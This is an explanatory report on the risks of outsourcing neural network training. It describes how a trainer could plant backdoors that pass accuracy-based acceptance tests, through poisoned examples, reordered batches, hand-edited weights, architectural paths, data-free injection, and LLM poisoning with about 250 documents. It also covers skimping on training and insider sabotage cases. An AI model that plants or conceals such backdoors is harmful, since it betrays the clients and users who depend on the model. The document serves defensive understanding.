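# Outsourcing the training of a neural network: loss of control over the model and the risks of handing over its training data

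## What does a developer hand over when someone else trains the model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends more on a large set of numbers, its weights, than on rules that a programmer wrote. Training is the computation that sets the weights. It takes many examples and, for a large model, more specialised hardware than most organisations own, so developers often pay another party to run it. In what follows, the client is the developer who wants the model, and the trainer is the outside party that runs the training. The term "trainer" also covers that party's staff, its subcontractors and anyone who breaks into its systems. Outsourced training is any arrangement in which the trainer, rather than the client, runs the training.

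Outsourced training is well established. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold training as a cloud service in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum price of $144 an hour two days before a research conference's deadline. Many clients now want to adapt a large language model to their own use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the client supplies the data and settings, the trainer operates everything else, and the client cannot independently confirm that the trainer did what the client ordered.

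### How training works

A network that recognises traffic signs, for example, takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each kind of sign. Its answer is the kind with the highest probability. The network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds further adjustable numbers (biases, usually counted among the weights) and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Gu and colleagues write the whole network as a function $F_\Theta$, where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights. In their setting, the client chooses the number, size and type of the layers, and the trainer has to find $\Theta$.

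For that the trainer needs training data: $S$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $z_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ turns the distance between the network's output and the correct label into a single number, which is small when the output is good. Training looks for the weights that make the total loss as small as possible:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

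In practice this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the software approaches a solution in small steps. At each step it runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, and works out the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then shifts every weight slightly the other way. In the simplest version the rule is

$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_t$$

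where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. For a language model the examples are passages of text, the label is the word or word fragment that comes next, and the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability. Fine-tuning follows the same procedure but starts from an existing model and continues on a smaller dataset for a particular use.

Training also involves randomness, typically in the initial weights and the order of the examples. The software draws both from a pseudo-random sequence that starts from a short, easily overlooked number called the training seed. Together with the data, code and settings, the seed largely determines the outcome of the run, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so anyone who has all four can come close to repeating it.

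When the trainer returns the model, the client usually decides whether to accept it by running it on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the client kept out of training. The model passes this acceptance test if its accuracy reaches a target. The target may come from the client's knowledge of the task, from a simpler model that the client trained in-house, or from the client's agreement with the trainer.

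A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only on inputs they choose. The input feature that activates it is the trigger. Suppose a car uses the sign-reading network above, and the network reads every stop sign correctly unless the sign carries a particular sticker, which is the trigger. When the sticker is present, the network reads the sign as a speed limit and the car drives through the junction. Gu and colleagues built a sign classifier with this kind of backdoor, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs barely dropped.

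### What passes to the trainer

The client gives up the least control when it rents machines and runs its own code on them. It writes the training program, picks the seed, and starts and stops the job. But while the job runs, the provider's disks and memory hold the data, the code, the weights, and any passwords or access keys the program uses to fetch data from elsewhere. The client can at least keep the validation set on its own machines and test the finished model there.

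A client that uses Amazon's Nova Forge depends on Amazon for the hardware, as in plain rental, and also for the starting weights, part of the data and often the training procedure. According to *Amazon Nova Forge*, published by Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the client sets up a cluster of Amazon's machines, starts from a partly trained Nova model, and mixes its own data with data that Amazon selected. The client can also use ready-made training recipes.

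Thinking Machines, an AI company, sells a service called *Tinker* that splits training between the client and the company. The client writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer. In one call to the service, the client sends a batch of data and a loss function, and the company's GPUs compute the gradients. Another call updates the weights. The client can download the trained weights and run the model elsewhere. The company doesn't receive the training program, but it still receives the data batch by batch. It promises to carry out "the exact computation you specified", but the client's computer receives only what each call returns.

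A fine-tuning service takes over the training loop as well. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on existing models, the client puts its examples in cloud storage and creates a service role, a set of permissions that Bedrock can assume. AWS's *Model customization access and security* explains that this role can read both the training and validation data, and that it also needs permission to decrypt them if the client has encrypted them. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who never sees the validation set used for the acceptance test. A client who uploads its only validation set loses that advantage, but can keep it by holding back a separate set for its own final check.

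The finished model then stays with Amazon. In *Encryption of custom models*, AWS promises that Bedrock uses the client's data only for the fine-tuning job, passes none of it to third parties, and keeps none of the training or validation data after the job ends. AWS also warns that a fine-tuned model can reproduce some of its fine-tuning data in its answers. Deleting the files therefore does not necessarily remove the data from Amazon's systems, because the stored model may still contain part of it.

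With proprietary models, the client may never hold the weights. It sends its data to the trainer and then queries a model that only the trainer can inspect, so it relies on the same company for training and for every later answer. It also depends on that company's business decisions. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on May 7, 2026, and restricted access further on July 2 for clients who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Remaining clients cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027.

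Other companies fine-tune and host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026), a profile on an investor's research site, describes one of the larger ones. A client selects a model or uploads its own, adapts it to its own data, and runs the result on the same platform. Fireworks counts Uber, Notion and Samsung among its customers, and it reported in July 2026 that 95% of the tokens (word fragments) it processed came from models specialised on customer data.

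A client can also commission a whole model. In March 2026 the French company Mistral AI launched a system for this called Forge, which is unrelated to Amazon's product. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Forge*, organisations can train on large volumes of internal documents, program code, structured data and operational records, and the company already works with the chip-equipment maker ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency, among others. An archive of this kind may show how the organisation works. The client hands over much more than in a typical fine-tuning job, where a few thousand examples may show only one task.

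How much the trainer sees depends on where the training happens. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, Mistral's head of product, Elisa Salamanca, said that training can run on Mistral's machines or in the client's own data centre, and that Mistral sees none of the data if the client uses its own data centre. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is plausible insofar as the client controls the machines. Data could still reach Mistral through the training software, which Mistral wrote, or through Mistral scientists, whom the client can pay to work alongside its own team. What those scientists can reach depends on the accounts the client gives them.

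In the remaining arrangement, a client may give a contractor an already trained model and its full training set, so that the contractor can keep the model up to date, convert it to run on smaller hardware, or audit it. Mistral AI offers both compression and continuing retraining in *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control*. Such work often requires training data, because compression can make a model less accurate until it is trained further, and retraining only on new examples can make it worse at what it did well before.

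The law can also require a developer to expose its model and data to auditors. The European Commission's *Annex 7*, part of the EU's AI Act, covers the outside assessors (notified bodies) that examine certain high-risk systems before they reach the market. Where relevant, an assessor receives full access to the training, validation and testing data. The full sentence, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits this access to what the assessor needs for its tasks and allows it to be remote, under security safeguards, so the developer does not always have to send a copy. The annex also allows access to the trained model and its parameters if the assessment requires it. An auditor with read-only access can copy the model and the data but cannot change the version the client goes on using, whereas a maintenance contractor can do both because it returns a new model.

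The table shows what the trainer or contractor can technically reach while the work goes on, whatever the contract permits.

| Arrangement | Training data | Training code | Seed | Weights | Validation set | Access keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines, client's own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the client tests there | Any that the code uses |
| Client's training loop, trainer's GPUs (Tinker) | Yes, batch by batch | Loss function and calls only | In part, through the order of the data | Yes | Only if the client tests there | None needed for the client's storage |
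| Fine-tuning service (Bedrock) | Yes | Trainer's own | Yes | Yes; the client may never receive them | Yes, if the client supplies it | Role that reads the client's storage, sometimes with decryption rights |
| Commissioned model, trainer's machines | Yes, often a large archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the client shares it for tuning | Any that the data transfer needs |
| Commissioned model, client's machines | Through visiting staff or the trainer's software | Trainer's own | As for data | As for data | As for data | Accounts for visiting staff |
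| Finished model and full data to a contractor | Yes, all of it | If the job includes retraining | If the training records include it | Yes, from the start | Often; for an EU assessor, where relevant | Depends on the job |

In almost every row of the table, the outside trainer can access the data and weights. The client has the most choice over the validation set and the access keys, and both are easy to protect. It can keep some test examples to itself and issue keys that open only one storage folder and expire when the job ends.

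### What the client takes on trust

A client who signs up for any of these services assumes, usually without saying so, that the trainer will follow instructions, keep the data secret, and use it only for the training. The client also assumes that the trainer can stop its own staff and intruders from tampering with the training or leaking or misusing the data.

A developer who outsources the training of a model assumes that the trainer will follow instructions. Jin and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy trainer could instead deliver a cheaper service than agreed, build in a bias, or plant a backdoor. They add that even honest companies have no good way at present to prove that they did the work as ordered, particularly when they cannot release the weights.

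The client mostly has to trust the trainer to keep its data secret and limit how it is used. Bedrock is a fair example because its documentation is unusually specific. By default, AWS encrypts custom models with its own keys, and it tells clients that they cannot view those keys or audit their use. A client can choose to manage the key itself, which lets it log Bedrock's requests for the key and withdraw access later. This is an improvement, but the log doesn't show what happened to the data after Bedrock decrypted it.

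Large cloud companies have strong commercial reasons to honour these three assumptions, since a proven case of tampering or misuse could cost them far more than one client's data is worth. But good faith alone is not enough to make the assumption about staff and intruders true. In October 2026, attackers reached customers' weights and datasets at Fireworks, and the software company Cursor said the part of the attack that affected it began with an access key it had given to Fireworks, Inc. Russia reported.

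### Why this is an insider's position

Security specialists distinguish outsiders, who have to break in, from insiders, who already have authorised access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the potential for someone to harm an organisation, even carelessly or unintentionally, through authorised access to it or understanding of it. CISA's *Insider Threat* counts contractors, vendors and people who help develop an organisation's products among its insiders. A trainer fits this description closely, even though its staff may never enter the client's building.

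Most defences against outsiders work by blocking people who lack permission, but the trainer has permission. Encryption protects stored files from a thief, but ordinary training needs readable data, so the client has to let the trainer decrypt it. AWS recommends a private network that keeps the client's data off the public internet. This blocks one way for outsiders to reach the data, but the training job still has access to it. Monitoring is also weaker, because the client is paying the trainer to read the whole dataset and rewrite every weight, and a log of that activity looks much the same whether or not someone also made a copy.

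Organisations can manage insiders with measures such as vetting staff, limiting what each person can open and withdrawing access promptly when someone leaves. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide has new material on access control, involuntary departures and AI. In outsourced training, though, the people who need vetting work for the trainer, and the client usually neither knows their names nor has any say in who joins the project. Even companies with money to spend on security face this risk. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, criminals bribed overseas support agents to steal customer data, in a breach that SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA’s New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* puts at $400 million. The agents could already open the records, so the criminals did not need to get past Coinbase's outer defences.

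## What can the trainer do that an accuracy test will not show?

Gu and colleagues wrote the acceptance test as a formal condition, then built models that met it and still misbehaved whenever a trigger appeared. The trainer returns weights $\Theta'$, and the client accepts the model if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of validation examples in $D_{valid}$ that the model labels correctly, and $a^*$ is the client's target. The client has fixed the layers, but the trainer controls everything else. It can add training examples with any labels, change settings such as the learning rate or the batch size (how many examples go into one step), or set the weights by hand.

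A dishonest trainer wants weights that pass the accuracy test but give wrong answers on inputs that carry a trigger. Gu and colleagues describe the trigger with a function $\mathcal{P}(x)$, which equals 1 if the input $x$ carries it and 0 otherwise. Whenever $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$, the backdoored network has to return a different label from the one an honestly trained network would return. The trainer chooses that label in advance in a targeted attack, while any wrong label is enough in an untargeted attack.

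These two aims barely conflict. Suppose a share $q$ of the validation examples happens to carry the trigger. The client's score is then

$$\mathcal{A} = (1-q)\,\mathcal{A}_{clean} + q\,\mathcal{A}_{trigger}$$

The client collected its examples without knowing about the trigger, so $q$ is almost certainly zero, which makes the second term zero however badly the model handles marked inputs. Even if 1% of the examples carried the trigger, a model that got 90% of clean examples right and every marked one wrong would still score 89.1%. With 1,000 validation examples, that 0.9-point drop is about the size of the variation expected by chance.

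### Digits and stop signs

The simplest way to build a backdoor would be to add a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first network's output. A client who specified the layers would notice the extra parts, so Gu and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network could do both networks' jobs by changing only its weights.

They began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this pixel was dark in every clean image. They copied a random share of the training images, lit the pixel in the copies, changed the copies' labels, and trained the network on both originals and copies. They did this 90 times, once for every way of mislabeling one digit as another.

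The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honestly trained network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower. They failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on marked digits at most 0.09% of the time. A more complex backdoor, which moved every marked digit up by one so that a marked 3 became a 4, worked on more than 99% of marked images. The network with that backdoor made slightly fewer mistakes on clean digits than the honestly trained one.

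The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. The trainer can easily add that many, though it would be hard for an outsider. In some runs, training did not converge until the researchers changed the learning rate and batch size, which only someone in charge of the run can do.

The second experiment produced the backdoored sign classifier mentioned earlier. It used 8,612 photographs of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each backdoored network was meant to classify a stop sign with its sticker as a speed-limit sign. The table gives the accuracy figures from Gu and colleagues and the result of an acceptance test with $a^*$ = 88%.

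| Network | Accuracy on unmarked signs | Acceptance test at 88% | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | Pass | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | Pass | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | Fail | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | Pass | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Two of the three backdoored networks pass the accuracy test, and a stricter target doesn't solve the problem. At 90% the yellow-square network fails as well, but the flower network still passes, and any target high enough to reject the flower network also rejects the honest one. The bomb network fails because it reads ordinary speed-limit signs poorly, and its score doesn't measure how it classifies a marked stop sign. A real trainer could avoid that failure by testing the network on the trainer's own examples and retraining it before delivery.

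Scores for each kind of sign would give a careful client a little more evidence. All three backdoored networks scored between 3.6 and 12 points lower than the honest one on unmarked speed-limit signs. But the client outsourced the training, so it has no honest network for comparison. An honestly trained network can also do poorly on one kind of sign.

Gu and colleagues also checked how much of the error came from the yellow sticker covering part of the sign. They used a backdoor that gave marked signs a random wrong label. The sticker lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network got only 1.3% of marked signs right. The backdoored network scored 86.4% on unmarked signs, so it would have failed a test that required 88%.

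They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network trained with the yellow square classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the backdoor could work outside the dataset, though one photograph can't establish how often this would happen on the road.

### Order, weights and architecture

Adding mislabelled examples leaves evidence in the training data, at least while the run lasts. Other methods leave the data alone.

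*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes attacks that change only the order of a network's training examples. Randomly chosen batches move the weights, on average, in a direction that suits the whole dataset, but someone who chooses the batches can move the weights in a different direction. The attacks slowed training or undid its progress. They also planted backdoors by using ordinary, correctly labelled examples whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned examples. A client who inspected every image and label would find nothing wrong, because the evidence would be in the order of the batches, which the client normally never sees.

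A trainer can also complete an honest training run and then edit the weights to add a backdoor. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin demonstrated this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. They altered chosen weights so that a few of the network's units responded to the trigger and passed a strong signal on to the output. In the road-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that became active only when the sticker was present, which helps explain why a few units can be enough. Direct editing leaves no poisoned examples to find, and the records of the training run can be accurate. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no practical inspection of the weights can find.

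A trainer who supplies the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, can also put a backdoor there. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a path through the layers that carries a signal from the trigger to the output. The backdoor is part of the program that describes the network, so retraining the weights does not remove it. Gu and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that the client specifies every layer and would notice a change. That assumption fits a client who rents machines and runs their own code, but it fits a commissioned model much less well, because the trainer writes the network's code and the client may never read it closely.

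### How few documents a language model needs

The acceptance test for a language model is usually a set of benchmark scores or a sample of answers that people judge. The trigger can be any phrase. A client is very unlikely to find even a three-token trigger by chance, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ such phrases.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much poisoned text an outsider who can slip documents into the training data would need to plant such a phrase. The researchers were mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million tokens of poisoned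 text.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

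One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models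 fine-tuned on clean data, so a client who used those benchmarks as an acceptance test would have accepted them.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish. A backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions in a particular situation might need more examples. The largest model tested was small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

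A trainer has several advantages over the outsider in this study. The outsider has to publish poisoned documents and hope that the developer collects them and doesn't filter them out. The trainer can put them straight into the dataset, and can add 2,500 if 250 aren't enough. Unlike the outsider, the trainer also decides when the model sees them. Souly and colleagues found that the way poisoned examples were spread over the batches affected how many the attack needed and how quickly the backdoor faded during later clean training.

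The trainer can also test the trigger on the finished model and repeat the training run if it fails. A trainer that runs the last stage of training can plant the backdoor then, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training before delivery. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a better guide to how little an outsider may need than to what a trainer can do.

### Doing less than the client paid for

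A trainer with no interest in backdoors may still stop training early to save money, since much of what it sells is computing time. Stopping after 80% of the steps saves about a fifth of the computation, and the last steps usually improve a model least.

An accuracy test protects better against a trainer who skimps on training than against a backdoor, because skimping tends to lower the score. How much it protects depends on the accuracy the client asks for. If full training would reach 90% and the client asks for 88%, the trainer can give up two points of accuracy and keep the savings. The gap between the target and what full training would reach may be wider when the client based its target on a simpler model trained in-house, since the client is paying for outside training because it expects a better model. A client who receives an 88% model can't easily tell whether the trainer skimped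 or the task was hard.

A trainer that also hosts the model can cheat after the client has accepted it. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider can fine-tune the model faithfully and still misbehave when answering queries, for instance by switching to a smaller model that costs less per answer. The acceptance test covers only the model in use on the day of the test, and a client without the weights can't compare that model with the one answering queries a month later.

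Jin and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to catch this kind of cheating. SVIP requires the provider to return some of the model's internal values, which help show whether a cheaper model produced the answer. With VTune, the client plants a harmless backdoor in its own training data and checks for it in the tuned model. If it is missing, the trainer probably never did the fine-tuning. According to Jin and colleagues, VTune catches only a trainer that skipped the fine-tuning completely. The poisoning results suggest that this is because a model can learn a backdoor from a few examples, so a shortened run might well include enough of them.

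Most commercial trainers are probably more tempted to under-deliver than to sabotage the model. Under-delivering pays immediately, requires no special skill, and is easier to explain away, because a model can disappoint for many innocent reasons.

### One employee acting alone

Any of this can happen even if the trainer's managers are honest. An employee with write access to the training data could add a few hundred poisoned examples before the run and delete them afterwards. The 420,000 tokens in the 2025 experiment amount to a few megabytes of text, a tiny addition to a large dataset. After the deletion, the stored data matches what the client sent, so a later audit of it finds nothing wrong. The backdoor remains in the weights, and the company delivers the model in good faith.

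Access logs, backups or a record of exactly what the job read might expose the change, but the client sees only a model that passes its test. The trainer holds all of this evidence, and an employee with enough access might be able to alter some of it.

An insider disrupted model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, although he was an intern there rather than an outside trainer. The story reached the international press in October 2024, when *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported his dismissal. The headline put the damage at $10 million, which ByteDance disputed.

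That November, according to TechNode (2024), ByteDance claimed that a doctoral student named Tian had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared resources. The company had dismissed him in August and later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) said the tampering targeted the company's infrastructure for training large language models. ByteDance denied this and said the interference affected one research project in its commercial technology team and none of its live services.

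聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, a Taiwanese news report, repeats another outlet's account, in which Tian allegedly wrote damaging code into a shared model, after which the training results swung up and down and the team couldn't work out why. It also quotes a ByteDance insider who said Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern. If this account is right, a team with full access to its own code and machines struggled to trace sabotage that was visibly spoiling its results, which a well-made backdoor would not have done.

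In October 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), relayed a Bloomberg report that the court had ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages. Tian told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong but called it a vigilante act. That is a much smaller offence than two months of tampering with code, and a finding of breach of contract fits either version. His new AI company has raised nearly $30 million.

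*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a second case in Beijing. In September 2024, an engineer named Wang logged in to a group of servers with his old password, which still worked about a month after his department was due to have moved off them. He ordered the deletion of another department's files, and 17 hours passed before anyone stopped it. The company lost 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models it had developed itself. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an acquaintance's models on his employer's machines. Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months and lost his appeal. A trainer that is late to revoke old access exposes its clients' data and models to the same danger.

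Both men disrupted their own employer's work in ways that people noticed. Neither case involved a paid trainer planting a backdoor in a client's model. The experiments prove that a trainer could do this, but whether one ever has is unknown. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a client whose model passed the acceptance test has no reason to complain, and a trainer that discovered an employee's backdoor would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet.

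## What does the original training data add to an attacker's power?

In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the trainer held both the model and the training data, but a company that hosts a finished model has its weights and may never have seen the training data. A client who hires a contractor to compress a model can choose whether to send the training data too. How much that choice matters depends on what an attacker can do with the weights alone.

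### Attacks with the model only

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the whole model but none of its training or test data. One target was a face-recognition network that anyone could download. They first tried adding a trigger to photographs from a different public collection and training the network a little further on them. The trigger activated the backdoor on 99% of photographs from that collection, but on only 36% of those from the network's own training data. The extra training changed the weights too little to override what the network had already learned about those faces.

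The method that worked starts with the trigger. Liu and colleagues chose its outline, such as a company logo, and adjusted the pixels inside it until a unit in the middle of the network responded strongly. They then had to replace the missing data. Reversing ordinary training, they held the weights fixed and changed an image until the network was almost certain that it showed person $n$:

$$x_n = \arg\min_{x} \left(1 - F_{\Theta,n}(x)\right)^2$$

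where $F_{\Theta,n}(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to that person. Each search began from an average of many public face photographs, and they repeated it for everyone the network could name. The resulting images rarely looked like the people concerned, but they did much the same job in training. Finally, they retrained the later layers on pairs of images, one with its proper name and one with the trigger and the attacker's chosen name.

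They did the same to networks that recognise speech, estimate age and judge the sentiment of a sentence. Across the four tasks, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points, and the trigger worked on 91% to 100% of marked inputs from the original data. The reconstruction was slow, though, taking about three and a half days on a laptop for the face network.

Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, avoided reconstruction by using material that had nothing to do with the model's task. They trained the changed network, with weights $\Theta'$, to minimise

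$$\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta'}(x), F_{\Theta}(x)) + \lambda \sum_{x \in D_p} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta'}(\tilde{x}), y_t)$$

$D_s$ is the unrelated collection, $D_p$ is a sample of it, $\tilde{x}$ is an example with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen label. The first sum is small when the changed network gives the same outputs as the original, so the original network's outputs replace the missing labels. The second is small when the trigger produces $y_t$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums, and the researchers adjusted it during the run.

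They used everyday photographs in place of the original training data to put a backdoor in a traffic-sign network. The backdoor worked on 94% of marked signs and lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 96.1%. They also used sentences from news articles to plant a one-word trigger in a language model that classifies film reviews. The trigger worked every time and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Putting a backdoor in the face network took them 14 minutes, on a faster machine than the laptop used in 2018.

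In 2024, Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, did without both substitute data and retraining. They choose one unit in the first layer and set its weights to zero except at the pixels that the trigger will cover, here called $\Gamma$. The unit's output is then

$$s(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_{n \in \Gamma} w_n x_n + b\Big)$$

The trigger $\delta$ makes this sum as large as possible, with the highest pixel value wherever the weight is positive and the lowest everywhere else. They set the bias $b$ so that the unit's output for the trigger is a chosen positive number $\kappa$. An ordinary image therefore switches the unit on only if

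$$\sum_{n \in \Gamma} w_n(\delta_n - x_n) < \kappa$$

Every term on the left is zero or positive, so when $\kappa$ is small the image must match the trigger almost exactly. One unit in each later layer amplifies the signal and carries it to the attacker's label. Cao and colleagues report that the trigger worked on every marked input in their tests and that accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

### The same backdoor with and without data

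Lv and colleagues also compared backdoor attacks made with and without the original training data. They attacked a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, first using the method of Gu and colleagues with the original data, then using their own method with unrelated photographs. With their own method, they tried two triggers, a plain patch and a pattern computed from the model. The table shows how often each trigger worked.

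| Trigger size | Original data | No data, plain patch | No data, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 95.3% | 52.0% | 90.8% |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 98.2% | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| 6 × 6 pixels | 99.5% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Having the original training data made a large difference only for the smallest plain patch, which covers less than 2% of the image. Accuracy on unmarked photographs hardly depended on the data. It was between 88.2% and 89.8% in all twelve cases, compared with 90.4% for the honest network.

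A computed pattern closes most of the gap, but the attacker has to use whatever pattern the calculation produces. That matters in the physical world, where a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign attracts less attention than a patch of coloured noise. The comparison covers one small image network and comes from a paper promoting an attack that needs no data, although the paper also reports the 52% result, which counts against that attack.

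### What the attacker learns from the data

An attacker who has the training data can see which triggers never occur in it by accident. Gu and colleagues could check the corner of every digit image before they chose a bright pixel there as their trigger. If some corners had already been bright, ordinary digits would have set off the backdoor, which would have lowered the network's accuracy and might have revealed the attack.

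Hong and colleagues, who planted their backdoors by editing weights, ran into this problem with photographs of house numbers. Some of the photographs already had a white lower right corner, so the researchers used a blue square as the trigger instead of a white one. For a face network they used a watermark, because the training photographs had no recognisable part of a face in the corners and the network mostly ignored them.

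An attacker without the data has to guess at such things. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that adds a small trigger detector to a finished network without retraining it. Lv and colleagues found that ordinary photographs of celebrities set the detector off, although most photographs of the kind the network was built to classify did not. An attacker who doesn't know what inputs the model will receive in use can't easily predict how often such false alarms will happen.

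Datasets often include annotations as well as labels. The road-sign photographs came with bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where each sign is. Gu and colleagues used them to put the sticker on the sign and scale it to the sign's size. They could not tilt the sticker to match the sign, because the dataset did not record the sign's angle.

With real examples, an attacker can also repair the damage that tampering does to accuracy. Lv and colleagues tested this on two large image networks with 1,000 classes each. Accuracy fell by 0.02 and 0.05 points when they used only five real photographs per class, and by 0.82 and 0.65 points when they used celebrity faces instead. Even the larger loss would rarely make a network fail an acceptance test, so the repair helps most against a client who checks each class separately. Hong and colleagues needed even less data to guide their direct edits to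 the weights. They used about 100 examples similar to the training data, which an attacker might find on the internet.

### Preparing attacks on a model the attacker doesn't have

The data remains useful to an attacker who has lost access to the model. Suppose a client stops trusting its trainer, discards the delivered model, and hires a second company to train a new one on the same data. The first trainer never sees the new weights, but it can train its own network on its copy of the data. Security researchers call this stand-in for the new model a surrogate.

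The attacker can use the surrogate to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make even an honestly trained model give a wrong answer. For an image, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights, and changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker then tries the altered image on the client's model. Networks trained on the same examples tend to share some weaknesses, so an image that causes an error in the surrogate has a fair chance of causing one in the client's model too.

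An attacker doesn't strictly need the original data to find adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers found them just by querying the target, and other work in which a single alteration misled networks with different architectures. But a surrogate model trained on the original data reduces the number of queries needed. The attacker can do nearly all the testing in private, whereas thousands of odd queries to the client's model might show up in a log.

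A backdoor gives an attacker more freedom than an adversarial example. Gu and colleagues compare their stickers with an earlier attack on stop signs, which required finding a pattern that an honestly trained network would misclassify. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose an ordinary-looking object and train the network to respond to it. A trainer who still controls the weights therefore has little use for a surrogate model.

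### When a finished model travels with its data

A maintenance contractor may receive both the finished model and the full dataset. It can then poison a copy of the data, retrain the model on it, and return the result as the update the client ordered.

This contractor also has an honest model to compare with its own, which the trainer of a new model lacks. In the road-sign experiment, the backdoored networks did noticeably worse than the honest one on unmarked speed-limit signs. A contractor with the honest model and the data can check for such a drop and continue training until it disappears.

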